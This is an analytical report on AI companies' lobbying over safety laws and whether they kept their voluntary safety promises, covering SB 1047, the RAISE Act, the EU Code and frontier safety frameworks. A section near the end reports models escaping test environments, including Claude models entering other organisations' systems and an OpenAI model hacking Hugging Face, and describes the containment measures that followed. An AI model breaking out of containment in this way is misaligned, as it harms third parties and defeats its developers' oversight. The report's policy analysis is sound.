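Even sincere managers may need the threat of a law to justify expensive safety work to investors. If lobbying removes that threat, they have less reason to keep their promises. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, described something similar. It said companies presented themselves in 2023 as worried about safety and in favour of regulation, but that consensus fell away as political power shifted towards deregulation. Within fifteen months, OpenAI's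 Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what AI Now called a minor safety provision.

One reply is that lobbying can improve a law instead of preventing it, because developers know things that legislators don't. Anthropic sent detailed proposals on SB 1047, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Lovely that his team was positive about most of them, but he was reluctant to accept the largest change, which would have moved enforcement from before a disaster to after it.

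But lobbyists can also mislead legislators. Lovely reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would make developers certify that their models could not be used to cause harm. The bill stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence different groups give American regulators. It uses software to extract citations from 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

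This counts against the idea that companies are an especially rich source of documented evidence. It is a poorer measure of first-hand knowledge, because an engineer who explains how a company tests its models may have nothing to cite. A study of public comments also leaves out what lobbyists say in private meetings.

A badly drafted law can do harm, so defeating one may benefit the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds this danger when a weak standard covers only the companies that adapt a general model. That finding gives frontier developers no reason to oppose a law merely because it regulates them.

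The history of SB 1047 also suggests that lobbying may weaken the threat of a law without removing it. Lawfare attributes Newsom's veto partly to arguments for self-regulation or for waiting on Congress. Yet California and New York both enacted lighter laws by the end of 2025, so companies still had reason to expect regulation.

### If competition is the problem, why oppose a law?

AI companies often say that competition prevents them from being safer on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea, according to AFP. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate.

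If competition is the obstacle, a law that binds every competitor should help. A company that blames competition and then opposes such a law seems to contradict itself. Lovely found a similar tension in 2024, when companies urged patience about regulation but treated the development of more powerful AI as "an all-out race".

A company that promises to govern itself can oppose a law without contradiction if the law would not bind its main rivals. This only partly justified opposing SB 1047, which would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. American rivals could not have escaped the bill by moving to Texas, but a Chinese company with no business in California could have ignored it. A developer worried about that company is consistent only if it asks for a wider law.

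Critics can accuse a company of contradicting itself without knowing its motives, because they only have to compare its public statements with its lobbying. But the contradiction doesn't show which position is wrong. Perhaps the company exaggerates competitive pressure and could be safer without a law. In that case, competition would be a weak excuse, but self-governance could achieve more than the company admits.

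### Trust in companies and their trade groups

Voluntary rules depend heavily on trust. As Rost observes, the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results. People who cannot check any of this have to go by a company's reputation, and lobbying can damage that reputation even if the company had good reasons for it. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely and honestly, wrote that its lobbying left them "disappointed but not surprised".

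The tobacco industry shows how much trust an industry can lose. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty now recognises an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under its guidelines, governments should reject non-binding agreements with tobacco companies, so a new voluntary code is not supposed to gain the companies anything. But the public, investors and governments may each react differently to political activity. According to Lyon and colleagues, the share prices of 91 companies rose after the *New York Times* exposed them in 2014 as donors to a secretive political group.

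Companies also behave differently, which is a reason not to distrust them all equally. Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which asked for changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. AI Now gave Anthropic less credit for the same conduct, describing it as dragging its feet into a "hedged statement of support".

A trade group's position may differ from a member's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic was offering to support an amended version, so it would be unfair to attribute all of TechNet's arguments to Anthropic. But members help sustain a trade group, and they can disagree with it publicly or leave, as Ford did in 1999 when it left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed climate legislation.

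### Lobbying for regulation: the "cartel" charge

Companies can also attract suspicion by asking for regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him but adds that this does not make all regulation futile. A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if smaller rivals must spend a larger share of their revenue to comply. For example, a $10 million safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

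In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (13 September 2026), Aidan Gomez, the Canadian AI company's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of using fear to win exemptions from competition rules and control over everyone else's standards. He called this "a cartel by any other name". Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) attributes a similar view to Zack Kass, a former OpenAI employee.

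Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three credit-rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

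Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, so it has its own interest in the outcome. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the charge. It notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The danger also depends on the rule's design. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have spared small developers, whereas a standards body run by three large companies could favour its founders even without a law.

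Critics can better judge a company's lobbying by asking what the proposed rule would do, whom it would bind, and whether its supporters would have to change their own conduct. If they instead treat opposition to regulation as proof of bad faith and support for it as proof of self-interest, a company can't earn credit with either position.

### What evidence would settle it?

Each charge predicts something different:

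| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The promises were insincere | Internal documents describe a safety rule mainly as a way to stop a law, or the company drops the rule soon after a bill fails | The company keeps an expensive rule after the bill fails, and supports a binding alternative |
| Lobbying removes the threat that kept companies honest | Lobbying makes a law less likely, and safety work then shrinks | A law remains likely despite the lobbying, or safety work continues without the threat |
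| The company contradicts its own plea about competition | It opposes a workable law that would bind its main rivals, and proposes no other | It opposes only laws that miss those rivals or would not work, and campaigns for a better one |
| Lobbying destroys trust | People who learn about both the safety rules and the lobbying rely on the rules less than people who learn only about the rules | The two groups rely on the rules equally |
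| Support for regulation serves a cartel | The rule shuts out capable newcomers and requires little change from its supporters | The rule is open to newcomers on published terms and makes its supporters do more |

The charge that safety work depends on the threat of regulation is especially hard to test. If a company cuts its safety work after a bill fails, the reason may be that a rival has just released a better model, not that the threat has gone. Comparing places with and without a law would not help much either, since Rost notes that developers apply the same safety policies everywhere. A better test would follow several companies over time and compare those that a proposed law would cover with similar ones it would not.

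## What have AI companies lobbied for and against?

AI developers have lobbied on safety law in California, New York, Brussels and Washington, often on different sides. Meta has resisted regulation the most and Anthropic the least. But there are limits to what Anthropic will accept, which became public when its draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026.

### State laws

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, feared being held responsible for what others did with modified copies.

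In July 2024 Anthropic proposed changes to the bill that included dropping a planned state agency and allowing enforcement only after a disaster. The next month legislators removed the agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a looser standard that courts already use in negligence cases. These changes won Anthropic's cautious support. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also backed the bill, but the three opponents remained opposed. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

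SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, met less resistance in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked California to avoid duplicate requirements by treating developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI could then have met California's requirements through commitments it had already made elsewhere.

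New York Governor Hochul negotiated a milder version of the RAISE Act, closer to SB 53, and signed it in December 2025. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from the $10 million the legislature had approved to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

In May 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing for state regulation with the White House's approval, even though President Trump had ordered a campaign against unwelcome state AI laws. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's complaint in 2024 that states should leave frontier models to Congress. OpenAI may have given up on Congress, or it may always have objected more to the contents of SB 1047 than to a state making the rules. Similar, light state laws would also cause fewer of the conflicts that OpenAI said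 it feared.

### The European Union

OpenAI lobbied on the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, according to documents that Billy Perrigo of *Time* published in June 2023. On this view, strict duties should apply to a company that uses a general model for something risky, such as screening job applicants, and not automatically to the model's developer. The final Act still put some duties on developers of general-purpose models.

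The Code of Practice divided the companies in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Both Meta and xAI were still subject to the Act.

Some signers still want a larger role in writing the rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight.

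### The campaigns for federal preemption

Overriding state AI laws was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, in return for developers working voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

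In the *New York Times*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. He thought ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology and objected that Congress was offering no federal rule in place of the state ones. But he accepted that a federal transparency standard might eventually replace state laws.

The effect of federal preemption depends largely on what replaces the state laws. Suppose a state requires developers to report dangerous incidents. If Congress overrides that law but requires the same reports nationally, the public loses nothing and companies deal with one office instead of several. If Congress overrides it and requires nothing, companies can stop reporting. Both are preemption, so a company's support for "a single national standard" is hard to interpret unless the company says what the standard should contain.

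### How much they spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) puts the third-quarter total lower, at nearly $6 million.

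The older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again outspent the other big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

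Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report.

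These totals are a poor measure of opposition to safety rules. Anthropic has supported more regulation than most of its rivals, and in the first quarter, when its lobbying spending hit a record, it was also fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In the second quarter, OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta lobbied on child safety and energy as well as AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

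AI lobbying money also goes to lobbying firms and comes from companies that use AI but don't develop it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, mostly for corporate interests (Moore, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026).

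### Two rival political networks

The industry has also funded election campaigning, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

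Much of this money went to two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors include Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman, his wife. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

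Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a slightly lower combined figure from *The Intercept*, $21.3 million, or over two-fifths of what the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a co-author of a law it disliked but didn't get a clear opponent of such laws in his place. His defeat may still have worried other legislators considering similar laws.

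In the November general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on seats that its candidates were likely to win anyway. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculated that the crypto and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

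These results should not be read as a vote on frontier AI rules. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by the side that wants more regulation. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, but people can oppose a data centre over its noise or electricity use without having an opinion on safety testing. The elections do suggest that the industry's money is less frightening to politicians than it seemed in 2025. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

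According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Hidden donors make it even harder to compare a company's politics with its safety promises.

### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

AI companies fought over the June 2026 executive order even though it was voluntary. After Anthropic announced Mythos, officials drafted an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of company executives.

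Trump called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a phone call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft order explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement. However, that provision would not have bound a later president.

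Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports the calls but not what the two men said, while Semafor's sources say they and Sacks persuaded the White House. Trump may not have needed much persuading, as one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation".

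White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with two other officials, despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony. LaCasse notes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the text was almost unchanged except for the review period, which was now up to 30 days. It is less clear who chose that number. Sacks called the 30-day period a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lobbyists at the firm BGR called the signed version only a "minor win" for the industry.

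Whether a review lasts 90 days or 30 could make a large difference in practice. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months, or about one every 15 days. If all of them had been reviewed, the government would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day period, and about two with a 30-day period. A shorter review is therefore easier for the testing centre to manage and cheaper for the companies, but it leaves less time to find and repair the vulnerabilities a model can exploit.

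Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that opponents of an orderly review would end up with something worse, because a government without a settled process would improvise in an emergency. Within weeks, the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, which seemed to support their warning. By the end of June, some people in the industry were wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

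### Calls for regulation, and an accord

In September 2026, several chief executives asked for more regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their increasingly urgent warnings met resistance in Washington, where neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. Politicians' reluctance partly excuses the companies for the lack of a federal law, but some of the same people had encouraged that reluctance. Musk supported a slowdown in September, four months after he helped to stop a voluntary review.

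That month, the industry got the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Zuckerberg was its main author. He raised the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated a draft, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The one-page text set no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sent representatives to the lunch where the others agreed to it. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". One would expect such an arrangement from a company trying to forestall a law, but a company that sincerely called for legislation and failed to get it might also sign because nothing better was available.

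### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic asked for regulation and also wrote a bill. It was circulating the draft among lawmakers when *Politico* published it on 16 October 2026. Many people who had regarded Anthropic as an ally were dismayed.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could not use this law to block a model even if testers were sure it would let criminals do $900 million of damage and injure 40 people.

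Anthropic took these thresholds from California's laws. SB 53 uses them to define which risks a developer must write about, but the draft uses them to limit when the government can step in. A high threshold matters much more in the draft because it leaves officials no power to act on risks below it, while developers covered by SB 53 can still choose to write about such risks.

To block the model, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

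The draft requires outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. However, evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The Commerce Department could not prevent this by setting standards for evaluators. The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the similar law in Illinois, so if the federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

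Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft. The act sets standards for evaluators and makes it easier to block a dangerous model. He finds Anthropic's draft better on a few points, including the security of AI companies and the risk of models escaping control. In October, the two bills treated most state laws the same way, but the revised FRONTIER Act before Congress in December leaves stronger state laws in place.

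Anthropic had some reason to fear giving officials broad discretion. The government had already restricted its models and was fighting it in court over its refusal to let the military use them without limits. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who has no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, had warned in June that officials could "weaponize" the review of new models against companies they disliked, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). That is a good argument for letting a judge review an order to block a model, but not for letting evaluators certify themselves or barring the Commerce Department from ever setting standards.

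TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Which rules do companies resist most?

| Type of rule | Support or acceptance | Opposition or limits |
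|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final RAISE Act. | Meta refused the EU Code. xAI signed only its safety chapter. |
| Testing | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the 90-day voluntary review. Anthropic's draft requires outside evaluators. | Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop the 90-day version. Anthropic's draft has no standards for evaluators. |
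| Liability | Anthropic and Musk backed the amended SB 1047. | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. |
| Licensing or blocking a release | Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. Anthropic's draft allows blocking by court order. | In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". |
| Preemption of state laws | OpenAI sought relief from state bills in 2025. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. | Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban in 2025. |

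AI companies most strongly oppose rules that would let outsiders delay a release or make the company pay for harm. They accept disclosure rules most readily, partly because most of them already publish safety frameworks. A developer's support for a disclosure law is therefore weaker evidence of its commitment to safety than support for a law that could cost it a month of sales.

The companies still differ so much that it is often misleading to treat them as one industry. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused the EU Code, and its chief executive helped to stop the May order, while Anthropic eventually took the other side each time. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but signed the Code and supported the order, even as its president was helping to fund a campaign for lighter regulation. The companies disagree less when the government asks for power to stop a model, since even Anthropic wanted that power to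 be hard to use.

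## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept many of the safety promises they made in 2023, especially the easy and visible ones. They have shown much less evidence of protecting their models from theft. By mid-2026, four leading developers had also weakened or dropped promises to stop work if a model became too dangerous. But OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for eleven days in September 2026, although no law required it to.

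Most of the argument over AI companies' voluntary safety promises is about promises they rewrote rather than broke. A borrower who promised to repay a loan in March breaks that promise if he misses the deadline, but rewrites it if he announces in February that he will pay in June. The lender goes without her money in March either way, but the announcement at least tells her what to expect.

### The 2023 White House commitments

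The most detailed check on the White House commitments comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. They answered each question for the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what the companies had published by the end of that year. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

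The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The companies that founded the Forum may already have been more careful, or better at publishing documents, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum improves its members' conduct.

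Scores also varied by subject. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is useful for safety but also good advertising. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.)

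A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to publish details of its defences that thieves could use. Some companies also had little to protect, since they mostly used other developers' models. The scoring was generous on other questions. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

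The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same mark as one that started testing because of its promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after making it.

### How much do the safety frameworks promise?

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve had done so, but six signers, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had not. This is one of the clearest broken promises on record, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

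Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

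These scores are very low, but few people would expect a young industry to match practices that airlines developed over decades. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

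The frameworks are weakest on the promises that might constrain companies most. Most companies leave themselves discretion over whether to pause development, and senior executives usually have the final say. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This may be partly a scientific problem, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the field lacks clear methods for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

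The SaferAI scores measure how much a company promises, not whether it keeps those promises, and a company that promises almost nothing will rarely break a promise. Stelling and colleagues give one example of a company falling short. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

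### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including questionnaire answers from five of the companies.

| Company | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
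| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Mistral | F | not graded |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. They wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

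The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' opinions, since each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The index also covers matters that have little to do with voluntary promises, such as military use of AI, and it counts whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. One reviewer heads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because readers can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

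### How the companies rewrote their promises

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had presented the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic cited competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules.

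Anthropic replaced the old promise with a policy that separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It added a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of those reports in some cases. Outsiders now learn more about the risks than before, but have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are too high.

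The argument about careless rivals is serious, because the world might well be less safe if Anthropic paused for six months and its customers moved to a developer with weaker safeguards. But the same argument would excuse almost any developer from stopping, since some rival would nearly always carry on. Accepting it would also mean dropping the promise when people would most want to rely on it.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was adding so much risk that Anthropic's own contribution would be small. Stelling and colleagues do credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length, which other companies have not always done.

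OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In the new version, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

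OpenAI also dropped a team effort to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. Stelling and colleagues consider the lack of such work a gap across the industry. But OpenAI now requires a written report to its internal Safety Advisory Group on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can still decide without the group, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want that power removed.

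xAI's changes are harder to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific danger thresholds and committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, had neither. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Perhaps xAI decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it gave no clear justification.

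Google DeepMind also made its safety framework less specific. The earlier version set one danger threshold at a model that could speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

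When AI developers tie their safety standards to their competitors' models, everyone's standards can fall even if each developer follows its own policy. Suppose two developers each allow themselves to release a model that is 10% riskier than the other's latest one. If they take turns doing so, the fifth release is about 61% riskier than the model they started from.

### Models that reached outside systems

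Several developers admitted in 2026 that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In OpenAI's most serious case, its AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

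These disclosures are evidence both for and against self-governance. The companies made embarrassing information public, and sharing information about dangerous capabilities was one of their 2023 promises. But the models escaped during testing, the activity that safety frameworks depend on most. Companies that test how dangerous a model is have to keep it contained while they do so.

Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack, while executives pressed for faster testing. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. There is also reason to be cautious about praising its openness about the hack, since a company has less to gain from silence when its victim may discover the break-in.

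Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there were. A developer that has reported none may have better controls than Anthropic, may have missed incidents, or may have kept quiet about them. If the public punishes only the companies that report incidents, other companies will learn not to report theirs.

### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described the pause and its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios.

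OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look continually for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a model in a training job from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

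Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day, Sam Altman said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

The training pause is the best evidence that a leading developer will stop expensive work for safety reasons without a legal order. OpenAI paused even though it had weakened its written pledge to do so. Companies can do more or less than they promise, so judging them only by their documents can be misleading.

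Still, the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start and when it was safe to resume. The company was also under unusual pressure, with the Hugging Face hack in the news and politicians paying attention. A pause of several months that let a rival take the lead would be harder, and no developer has yet gone through one.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

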